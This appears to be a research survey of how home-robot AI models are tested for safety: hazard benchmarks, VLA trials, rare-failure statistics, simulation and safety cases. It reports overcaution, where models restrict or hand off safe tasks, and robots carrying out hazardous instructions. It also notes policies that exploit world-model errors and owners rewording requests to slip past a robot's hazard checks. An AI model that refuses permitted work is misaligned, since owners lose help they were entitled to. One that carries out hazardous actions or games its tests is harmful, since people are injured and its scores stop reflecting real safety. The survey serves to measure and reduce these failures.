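A robot can make a mistake by doing something dangerous or by refusing something safe. A single accuracy score adds these errors together, although one may burn a child and the other usually annoys the owner. The single-action test by Farag and colleagues shows the problem well, because it has 500 hazardous actions and 500 safe ones:

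| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions it missed | 41 | 13 |
| Safe actions it refused | 33 | 80 |
| Total errors | 74 | 93 |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 90.7% |

Qwen3-32B has the higher accuracy but misses about three times as many hazards, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy (the last row) would choose the more dangerous model.

The balance also depends on how common hazards are. Half of the test actions were hazardous, but most of what a robot does in a home is harmless. Suppose it considers 10,000 actions, of which 100 are hazardous, and the models make errors at the same rates as in the test:

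| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions missed | About 8 | About 3 |
| Safe actions refused | About 653 | 1,584 |
| Accuracy | 93.4% | 84.1% |

The gap in accuracy is now much wider, although neither model has changed. A robot that approved everything would be 99% accurate but miss all 100 hazards.

An assessor choosing between the models has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one missed hazard. In this example, GPT-5-mini avoids about 5.6 more hazards but refuses about 931 more times, or roughly 166 times for each additional hazard avoided. That may be worthwhile if the hazard is drain cleaner within a toddler's reach, but not if it is a scratched table. The robot should therefore be more cautious with some kinds of object than with others.

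Needless refusals can also lead to injuries. An owner whose robot won't change a light bulb may climb the ladder himself. If the robot refuses every third request, he may learn to word his requests so that it doesn't recognise the danger.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, report the two kinds of error separately for much newer models. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. In the single-image tasks, a model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. To pass, it has to choose the right response, explain the danger where there is one, and give a workable next step. Four of the 16 models in the comparison scored as follows on single images:

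| Model | Passed | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

The two lower-scoring models are only 3.5 percentage points apart, but they would behave differently in a home. Gemini 2.5 Pro would often hold up harmless chores, while Qwen3.5-4B would go ahead with most of the tasks that needed a refusal, a question or a precaution.

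The newest models rarely approved a plainly harmful request. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so on single images, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.4% of cases. Most of their errors were on ordinary requests that needed some care, or none. The last column overstates how obstructive they are, because it counts any response other than going ahead. For example, it counts a model that adds an unnecessary "carry it slowly" as restricting the task.

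The test is also lenient because a model can pass by naming only half of the precautions in the reference answer. For example, if the reference answer for handing someone a knife were to turn the blade away and wait for a firm grip, a model that mentioned only turning the blade away could still pass.

### Moving the arm

A model that plans well usually still passes its instructions to a VLA, which may not recognise a bad instruction. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of scenes that need almost the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the hazardous one. A robot that can do the safe task is therefore unlikely to fail at the hazardous one for lack of skill.

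The researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 recordings of safe tasks, then tested them in simulation on ten pairs of safe and hazardous tasks. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones after training.

A low completion rate on hazardous tasks can be misleading, because the robot may have tried and dropped the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded when the robot reached a point where the harm was about to happen. π0 got that far in 61% of the hazardous trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the task. Two other VLAs, NORA and VLA-Adapter, were tested on a task that involved pushing something into a power socket. NORA completed it in 34% of trials and VLA-Adapter in 36%, but NORA reached the critical point in 62% and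 VLA-Adapter in only 46%. NORA was therefore arguably more dangerous, despite completing the task slightly less often.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm, with a soft dummy in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for the other dangers. They ran 100 trials for each instruction and then retrained π0 with added examples of refusing:

| Task | Completed safe version | Completed hazardous version | Completed hazardous version after refusal training |
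|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaners | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that a VLA's skill can carry over to dangerous instructions, because it comes from tests on a physical arm. The extra training helped a great deal, as the arm then completed the hazardous task in only two of 500 trials and its average success on safe tasks hardly changed.

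In those extra examples, which the software produced from the same kinds of scene as the test, the robot moves towards the object and then returns to a resting position. The result shows that π0 can learn to refuse the kinds of danger it was trained to refuse, but a home will contain others. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that looked alike, including the one with the baby. The real arm made no such error in 100 trials, which suggests that simulation poorly predicts which hazards will cause trouble later.

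Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the VLA unchanged and having another model approve its actions. That model caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring. It also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Refusal training and a separate checking model have different weaknesses, so a maker could reasonably use both.

An arm can also hurt someone while carrying out a perfectly sensible instruction. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated tabletop tasks with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. They ran 50 trials for each combination of model, task and setting. A trial counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed too hard or came too close to something hot. They report full results for four models:

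| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 48% of the time, but one in eight of those successes was unsafe. The share was three in eight for ACT, an older method that learns by copying demonstrations. ACT's failures were also more dangerous, as most of them broke a safety limit too.

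The more capable models were safer in this test, which seems to contradict the results from Chen and colleagues. The two tests probably measure different things. Keeping an arm away from a hot pan depends mostly on seeing and moving well, so better training helps. Deciding whether to put a phone on the cooktop takes judgement, and a steadier arm only makes the robot more likely to succeed in putting it there. A maker therefore can't use good collision results as evidence about how a robot handles semantic hazards, such as the phone on the cooktop.

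Lyu and colleagues also measured how long the arm spent close to a safety limit. In one trial, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time in or beyond a warning zone. Rearranging the scene or degrading the camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. An assessor with limited time should therefore move the furniture and dim the lights before rewording the instruction.

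### Stopping and asking for help

A robot may have to change its plan during a task. In the longer tasks from Cui and colleagues, the model receives two to eight images in order and has to respond to the latest one. In these tasks, it can also recover from a failure itself or hand the problem to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 61.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 57.2%.

Models can recognise a danger and still respond to it inadequately. When GPT-6 Astra rightly chose to continue with precautions and correctly explained the danger, its precautions or next step were still inadequate 27.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 20.2%. In a home, for example, a robot might identify soup as too hot for a child but then put the bowl within her reach to cool.

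Claude Opus 5.5 also handed over 22.2% of the problems that it could have fixed itself. It failed to call a person in about 9% of the cases that needed one. The percentages imply that there were only about 53 such cases, so it made five errors, too few for a precise rate. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, tried to fix 84.9% of these cases itself instead of calling a person.

Safety training can make a model ask for help too often. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on examples of safe responses. It stopped trying to fix problems that needed a person, but it also handed over 55.6% of fixable problems, up from 7.1% before the training. It restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks in the longer sequences. A remote operator watching several robots would soon get more calls than they could answer, and an urgent call might have to wait.

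Among developers of commercial robot models, Google DeepMind has made the clearest claims about stopping. In July 2026, Hansen and Xu called Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest model and reported that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The company says the model stops a humanoid robot for a person and lets it resume work only when the area is clear.

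They also introduced a benchmark for a model that directs a VLA. It tests whether the model enforces safety rules, watches the surroundings, recognises when a task isn't physically feasible and asks a person for clarification. This is more useful than testing whether the model can name a likely injury, because it concerns how the model directs the robot. But the developer chose the tests and ran them on its own model, so a buyer should treat the results as a claim to check. The buyer would need to know how often the robot fails to stop for a person, and how often it stops when nobody is there.

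### How far an assessor can rely on the scores

Most of these results come from artificial scenes, and only one group used a real robot:

| Study | What the model was shown | Where the correct answers came from | Did a robot move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | AI-written scenes, generated images and video | Human raters | No |
| Pu and colleagues | Simulated and generated video | Human annotators | Only in the clips |
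| Farag and colleagues | Written descriptions of rooms | Fixed rules, drafted partly with AI | Only in a text simulator |
| Cui and colleagues | Frames from generated video | AI drafts that human experts reviewed | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated scenes and a real table | The design of each pair | Yes, in simulation and on one type of arm |
| Lyu and colleagues | Simulated tabletops | Measured limits, such as force and distance | Only in simulation |

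Artificial scenes make it possible to test how a robot responds to danger without, for example, putting a real toddler beside a pan of oil. But generated pictures are usually made to show the hazard clearly, whereas in a real kitchen it may be behind a cereal box or in an unlabelled bottle.

The wording of a task can also reveal the answer. When Cui and colleagues removed the images from the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still passed 32.3% of them, compared with 50.3% when the images were included. A real request such as "put that away" would contain far fewer clues.

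Small differences between the models' scores mean little because some of the official answers are debatable. Extra experts who labelled 320 of the tasks from scratch agreed with the official answers 94.0% of the time for single images and 91.7% for sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on single images by 0.3 percentage points, or about three tasks. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because it helped review the answers before taking the test, but Claude, which had no part in making the test, still came first.

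Scores may also rise partly because later models have been trained on the test questions. Several of these teams have put their test material online, where developers may collect it for training, even by accident. Developers can also train for a particular style of test, as Google DeepMind showed with 200 extra images, without making the robot equally safe elsewhere.

Another limitation of the tests with moving arms is that neither Chen and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues tested the VLAs that Figure and Google DeepMind now use in humanoids. The physical trials covered five tasks on an arm at a table. Two hazardous completions in 500 trials are still far too many for a robot that gets hazardous instructions every day.

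A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a robot hands a dangerous object to a dummy in 82 of 100 trials, nobody should use it near a baby, even if the test was artificial. A good result justifies testing the actual robot.

For those tests, an assessor can borrow the paired design and write a private set of tasks for the rooms where the robot will work, with a safe and a hazardous version of each. For example, they could ask the robot to put a toy in the crayon drawer in the safe version and a bottle of tablets there in the hazardous one. The assessor would record separately whether the robot noticed the danger, what it planned, how much of the task its arm completed and whether it asked for help. They should repeat the tests after a software update, because an update that makes the model better at tidying may also make it better at carrying out the hazardous tasks.

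## How much testing would show that injuries are rare?

Testing before sale finds frequent dangers quickly but can easily miss rare ones. A robot that scalded someone once in every thousand deliveries of hot tea would still complete 100 test deliveries without an accident about nine times out of ten. A maker can use simple statistics to work out how many trials or hours of testing it needs before it can claim that serious injuries are rare, and it usually needs far more than it has.

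### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

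p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the robot's true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. The robot may fail much less often than that, but one that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean trials. By the same standard, the failure rate could be as high as 5.8% after 50 clean trials and 13.9% after 20, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Most research studies of robot models use only about 20 to 40 trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

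The rule also applies to hours of use. To claim fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a maker needs about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to log those hours. Even if Agility's Digit robots had caused no serious injuries in their 65,000 hours of work, the true rate could still be as high as about 46 per million hours, and those robots worked behind barriers.

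A start-up with ten test robots could show much less. In six months of eight-hour days, the robots would work about 14,600 hours. Even if they caused no serious injuries in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every 4,900 hours, or one every 20 months in a home where the robot works eight hours a day.

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. If the robot seriously injures someone during the test, the maker needs more hours to support the same claim:

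| Serious injuries during the test | Hours needed to claim fewer than one per million | Days for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 375 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 593 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 787 |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 969 |

The same multipliers apply to trials. The robot arm that completed two hazardous tasks in 500 trials after refusal training could have a true rate of about 1.3% (6.3 divided by 500).

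A robot can also meet the claimed limit and still fail the test. If its true rate is one serious injury per two million hours, half that limit, it has a 78% chance of seriously injuring at least one person in three million hours. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned controllers, has the same problem. About 45 clean trials are enough to show with 90% confidence that a controller fails less than 5% of the time, but the number needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. The maker can't solve this by restarting the count after each injury, because even a dangerous robot will eventually have a clean stretch by luck.

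### What a small rate means in daily use

A low rate of unsafe acts per task can still mean many unsafe acts when robots do many tasks. At 50 tasks a day, one unsafe act per 1,000 tasks amounts to one every 20 days in each home, or 500 a day across 10,000 homes. Most of these acts would hurt nobody, since an adult will usually notice a mug on a low table before a toddler does. But the 300 clean trials above could not rule out an unsafe act every two days in each home, a rate few parents would knowingly accept.

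The target of one serious injury per million hours also allows many serious injuries if enough robots are in use. If 10,000 robots each work eight hours a day, they work about 29 million hours a year and could seriously injure about 29 people each year while meeting the target.

### Why a clean record may count for less

Robot trials are rarely independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, has robots do a series of jobs without resetting the scene, so each job starts from the state the last one left. Its developers warn that counting those jobs as separate observations would understate the uncertainty. Trials in the same kitchen have a similar problem because they share lighting, a worktop and cups.

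A common approximation shows how much this matters. If a tester runs m trials in each home, and r is the correlation between results from the same home, the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 300 trials without an injury are spread over 30 homes, and results within the same home have a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 107 independent trials. The upper limit on the injury rate then rises from 1% to 2.8%. If every trial in a home always had the same result, the 300 trials would count as only 30, and the limit would be about 10%.

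Homes also differ, so a robot with a low average failure rate can still be very dangerous in a few of them. Suppose the robot never fails in 98% of homes but fails in 5% of tasks in the rest, perhaps because its cameras don't reliably detect glass doors. The average is one failure per 1,000 tasks, but a family with glass doors would see two or three failures a day. A maker that tested the robot in 30 randomly chosen homes would have a 55% chance of including none of the homes where it fails.

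Test results also say little about places outside the operating domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes this explicit by splitting the overall failure probability in two:

P(failure) = P(failure inside) × P(inside) + P(failure outside) × P(outside)

If a robot fails once in 1,000 tasks inside its operating domain and once in ten outside it, and 2% of its tasks fall outside, it fails about three times in 1,000 tasks overall. Most of those failures come from conditions that nobody tested. Exponent gives the example of a mobile robot validated in mapped warehouse aisles but perhaps not for loading docks.

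A model update may invalidate earlier results. If a maker updates its 1,000 robots every month, together they run each version for only about 240,000 hours. Even if no serious injuries occur in that time, the true rate could be as high as 12.5 per million hours. Some evidence remains valid after an update, such as tests of the battery or of an unchanged safety computer. But small tests are poor at showing whether the new model is better or worse than the old one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each model.

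A robot can also have a clean safety record because it does nothing. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on 200 household tasks in simulation. Without extra training for these tasks, the models followed the safety rules in 78% to 83% of trials but completed less than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of the trials that counted as safe, the robot never touched any of the objects involved. In trials where it did touch one, it broke a safety rule 30% to 54% of the time.

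Training made one of these models, π0, safer when it touched something, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it touched things much more often. An assessor should therefore count only the trials in which the robot attempted the task. Assessors should be similarly careful when counting hours, because a night on the charger adds eight hours to the record but no evidence of how the robot behaves around a child.

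### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than injuries, so a maker can measure their rate in much less time. Suppose one in every 1,000 hot drinks left within a child's reach causes a serious scald. To show that the robot causes fewer than one serious scald per million hours, the maker would need to show that it leaves a hot drink within reach less than once per 1,000 hours. That takes 3,000 hours of testing without a drink left within reach, instead of three million hours without a serious scald.

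That saving depends entirely on the ratio. If one in 100 of those drinks caused a scald, the same 3,000 hours would not rule out a rate of ten scalds per million hours. The ratio for people may not apply to robots, because a parent who puts down a hot mug often stays in the room, whereas a robot leaves for its next job.

Engineers had a similar argument about automated cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that they rarely kill people. Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, replied on a mailing list that crashes might be more important to count, and that about one million miles would then be enough. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to drive in the same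 range of conditions as human drivers, and meet each as often.

Someone also has to notice the near misses. The robot's own model won't report dangers it doesn't recognise, such as whole grapes on a toddler's plate. Recording only whether the robot finished its task would also miss many of them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the trained models broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful trials. A maker that relies on near misses should have people check a random sample of the robot's work, including work that seemed to go well.

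### Testing the hard cases

Most hours in a home are uneventful, so a tester can save time by staging difficult situations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this in software by searching for the conditions in which a robot succeeds about half the time and concentrating its tests there. For a home robot, a tester might send a child-sized dummy across its path a hundred times in an afternoon.

Testing a robot on hard cases gives its failure rate in those cases. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, testers also need to know how often those cases occur. If the robot hits the dummy in two of 100 trials, and a real child runs across its path once every 50 hours, it will hit the child about once every 2,500 hours. If the child does this once an hour, it will happen about once every 50 hours. Testers can measure the robot's failure rate in a laboratory, but they need data from real homes to know how often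 children run across its path.

Staged tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A pass mark of zero failures means little unless the maker says how many trials it ran. *ROBOGATE* requires zero collisions before a robot passes, but by the rule of three, zero collisions in 30 trials would still be consistent with a collision rate of about 10%.

### Checking simulation against real robots

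A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without hurting anyone. Its results are useful only if they match those from a real robot, so several groups have run the same tasks on both.

Peng and colleagues did this with three trained VLAs. They tested 12 combinations of model, task and conditions, running each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot arm. The correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule. A correlation of 1 means that the results rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

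The simulator could therefore show which model was most likely to do the job, but it was almost useless for predicting how often each one would do something unsafe. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because the researchers matched the scenes only approximately, and a person judged the real trials while software judged the simulated ones. Twelve pairs of results are also a small sample. The same kinds of mistakes did appear in simulation and on the real arm, though. For example, one model knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both.

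*X2Real* (2026), *DREAM* (2026) and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) also report high correlations, but for success at the task and not for safety:

| Study | What the comparison covered | Correlation for task success |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Three models, 12 combinations, 30 real trials of each | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | One model on general tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | The same model with three precision tasks added | 0.74 |
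| *DREAM* | Three models on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Simulated results against 752 real trials of picking up objects | 0.96 |

A simulated injury rate can be wrong even when it correlates highly with the real rate. In *DREAM*, the simulator ranked the three models correctly but put most success rates 7 to 14 percentage points too low. If a simulator always showed exactly a tenth of the real injuries, its correlation would be a perfect 1, but a maker that relied on its figures would expect one injury for every ten that occurred.

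A maker can correct for such errors by running some of the simulated scenes on a real robot as well. Badithela and colleagues take the average result from many simulated scenes and add the average difference between real and simulated results in the scenes they ran both ways. Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The maker sets up 50 of those scenes for real, and the robot fails in 10% of the real trials but only 6% of the simulated ones. Adding the difference of 4 percentage points to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. The method gives a valid margin of error, provided the scenes are a random sample of the places where the robot will work.

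In the experiments, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. That helps measure ordinary success rates but doesn't solve the problem of rare injuries. Even if a 25% reduction applied to injury testing, the maker would still need 2.25 million hours instead of three million. And if no injuries occur in the real trials, they give little idea of how wrong the simulator is about injuries.

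*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the test runs during the model's development took place in simulation, but that real trials were still necessary to judge the model's quality.

### Learned world models as simulators

Building a conventional simulator of a kitchen means modelling every object in it, including ones that are hard to simulate, such as tea towels and soup. A learned world model avoids much of this work. It is a video model that takes a picture of a scene and a planned series of robot movements and generates what the robot's cameras would see next.

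In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked a Google DeepMind world model against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a VLA and five tasks for a two-armed robot. For the best version, they compared predicted and real success rates after changing the background, adding distracting objects or swapping in an unfamiliar object. The correlation was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a few conditions, and the predicted success rates were too low.

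The world model was more useful for finding dangers. The researchers used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table, then let the VLA act in the generated video. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving the scissors that were in the way. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things.

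This method can show that a danger exists but can't yet show that it is rare. The generated episodes last eight seconds, which is far too short to show a pan boiling dry. Objects sometimes appear from nowhere, and the model simulates contact between the robot and small objects, such as tablets or grapes, poorly. World models can also make a robot's performance look better than it is. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of robot model on four tasks and found that scores in the simulator correlated strongly with real-world scores but were slightly higher.

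A maker should also avoid testing a robot in the same world model used to train it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that training can exploit the errors that a test is supposed to find. If cups in the world model never tip over when an arm brushes against them, the robot may learn to brush past cups, and a test in the same model won't reveal the problem.

### Sharing evidence across robots

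A maker can reach three million hours sooner by adding up the hours of every robot it has sold. This works if the robots have the same hardware and software and do similar work in similar places. A thousand robots in tidy flats without children provide very little evidence about safety in a house with children.

Sharing evidence between different robots is harder to justify, especially evidence of safety. Google DeepMind uses the same version of Gemini Robotics 1.5 to control two different two-armed robots and the humanoid Apollo. If the model makes one of them put bleach in a drinking cup, the makers of all three have reason to worry. But a good record on a tabletop robot is no evidence about whether Apollo will fall on someone.

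Rival makers could also share data on near misses. They would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss and how to count operating hours.

### What automated driving has shown

Automated driving is the closest precedent. Kalra and Paddock started from the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles at the time.

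They concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) later criticised RAND and two companies for basing their estimates of billions of miles on an approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The figure of 275 million doesn't depend on that approximation.

Large fleets have since supplied much of the missing evidence. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported 270 million miles without a human driver in five US cities. It says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. With this many crashes, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

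The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles at the national rate, which is too few for a precise comparison. The figures also come from Waymo itself, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo gathered this evidence while carrying passengers, so its record doesn't contradict what Kalra and Paddock said about testing before release. Robot makers will probably also have to gather evidence after release, which is one reason to release robots in stages. They still need much more operating experience. At 25 miles an hour, driving 270 million miles takes about 11 million hours, more than 160 times the hours Agility reports for Digit.

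Robot makers also lack two things that made Waymo's comparison possible, the first of which is a human baseline. Waymo can compare its cars with people driving on similar streets because US authorities have counted crashes and estimated mileage for decades. Hospitals count scalds, but nobody counts how many cups of tea people carry, so a maker can't tell whether its robot spills more or less often than a parent does. The studies of workplace robot accidents also lacked a count of the underlying activity.

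The second is common reporting. Waymo's crash reports go to the US road safety regulator under an order that also covers its competitors. Home robots have no equivalent, and the best-known injuries from humanoids became public because bystanders filmed them. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit puts humanoids about a decade behind automated cars in systems for collecting and learning from failures. His company may benefit if robot makers believe this, but the missing baseline supports his general point.

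A maker could start to build a baseline during its own home trials. For a month before the robot arrives, volunteer families could record how many hot drinks they carry, how many they spill and how many they leave within a child's reach. The maker could then count the same things for the robot. A few hundred homes would be far too few to compare rates of serious scalds, but the maker could learn whether the robot leaves hot drinks in dangerous places more often than the family does.

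## What should a safety case for an embodied agent contain?

A robot maker can rarely run enough tests to show directly that serious injuries are uncommon, so it has to combine its test results with other reasons for confidence, such as a light arm, a reliable speed limit and a ban on risky tasks. The maker explains in the safety case how these reasons fit together, so that a reviewer can check each step.

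Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal and the company shows how it meets that goal. This flexibility suits AI-driven robots, which change faster than detailed standards do, but it also means that the company selling the robot writes the argument for its safety.

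### The parts of the case

| Part | What makes it adequate |
|---|---|
| System and version | Someone else could rebuild the exact robot that the maker tested |
| Operating domain | The robot or its owner can check every condition |
| Hazard log | Each hazard has a cause and a measure against it, and the log shows how the team searched |
| Safety requirements | Each one sets a limit that a tester can measure |
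| Evidence | It comes from the same version and domain, and includes failed tests |
| Behaviour outside the domain | The robot notices that it has left and has something safe to do |
| Misuse and intrusion | The safety limits hold whatever anyone tells the robot |
| Human supervision | The supervisor has the view, the time and the controls to step in |
| Residual risk | The maker states who could still get hurt, how badly and how often |
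| Monitoring and expiry | The maker names the events that void the case and the person who acts on them |

A safety case has to specify the versions of the AI models, their standing instructions and the safety software as well as the hardware. A robot maker may not control all of these. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside developer can update a model without the system owner's control. If a home robot gets its plans from such a model over the internet, its behaviour could change while the safety case stays the same. To prevent this, the maker could fix the model version by contract and repeat its tests before accepting a new one.

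A vague operating domain, such as "tidy homes", is almost useless. Owners need conditions they can check, such as "one floor, no loose rugs and no child under 12 in the home". The robot can detect stairs from its map, but probably only the owner knows that a grandchild is coming on Saturday. The maker therefore has to decide who checks each condition, and how often.

The robot will sometimes leave its domain anyway. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tells developers to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions and has a strategy for keeping risk low outside it. Suppose the grandchild arrives early, while the robot is carrying a pan of soup. If the robot froze, it would still be holding the hot pan, so it might instead put the pan at the back of the worktop,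 fold its arms and call the owner. The maker also has to specify who can tell the robot to resume.

A human supervisor counts as a safeguard only if they intervene when the robot makes a mistake. Habli and colleagues warn that oversight suffers in organisations where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system. At home, an older man might watch the robot put his tablets in the wrong box and assume it is right. The maker could test for this by having the robot make harmless mistakes on purpose and counting how many people stop it in time.

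Habli and colleagues ask who benefits from a system and who bears the residual risk. A home robot may keep its owner's kitchen tidy, but a neighbour in the flat above gets only the added risk of a battery fire. The maker should therefore state the neighbour's risk separately instead of averaging it with everyone else's.

A safety case also needs to state what would invalidate it, because its assumptions can turn out to be wrong. For example, the argument no longer holds if the maker assumed the robot would leave a hot drink within a child's reach less than once per 1,000 hours, but the fleet does so five times as often. A serious injury, a new gripper or an untested task should also void the part of the case it affects. Lee and colleagues add that developers may discover new capabilities in an AI model after its release, so the maker has to keep looking for new hazards as well as counting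 known ones.

### Drawing the argument

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and it is easy to miss a gap in that much prose. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements, which could look like this for a robot that serves tea:

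| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot serves tea without scalding the resident |
| Strategy | How the goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately about filling, carrying and handing over the mug |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This resident, this flat, software version 4.2 |
| Assumption | Something the maker takes as true | The resident is sitting down |
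| Justification | Why a step is reasonable | The robot does nothing else with the mug |
| Solution | Evidence | The report on 600 test handovers |

The main goal goes at the top of the diagram, and lines connect it to smaller goals until each one is supported by evidence. A diamond marks a goal that still needs support, so a reviewer can quickly see what is unfinished. In this example, the justification is wrong because the robot also collects the mug afterwards and may tip out what is left. A reviewer is more likely to notice this error in a diagram than deep in a long document.

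A small black square marks an assurance claim point, where the maker has to add a separate argument for trusting that step. For example, Hawkins and colleagues put one on the list of hazards. Measures against every listed hazard are of limited use if the team missed the dangerous ones, so the maker has to explain who looked for hazards, how they did it and who checked the result.

Some engineers use a similar scheme called claims, arguments and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case for an AI model in which evidence is attached directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. The tea example would have the same gap if the maker put the test report directly under the claim that the resident is safe, without arguing why a handover in the laboratory resembles one in her living room.

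### What the York methods add

GSN shows how to draw an argument but not what to argue. Researchers at the University of York have written three sets of guidance on what to argue for autonomous systems. The guidance includes patterns, which are partly completed diagrams that a maker can adapt. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous, so the maker should check each pattern against its own robot.

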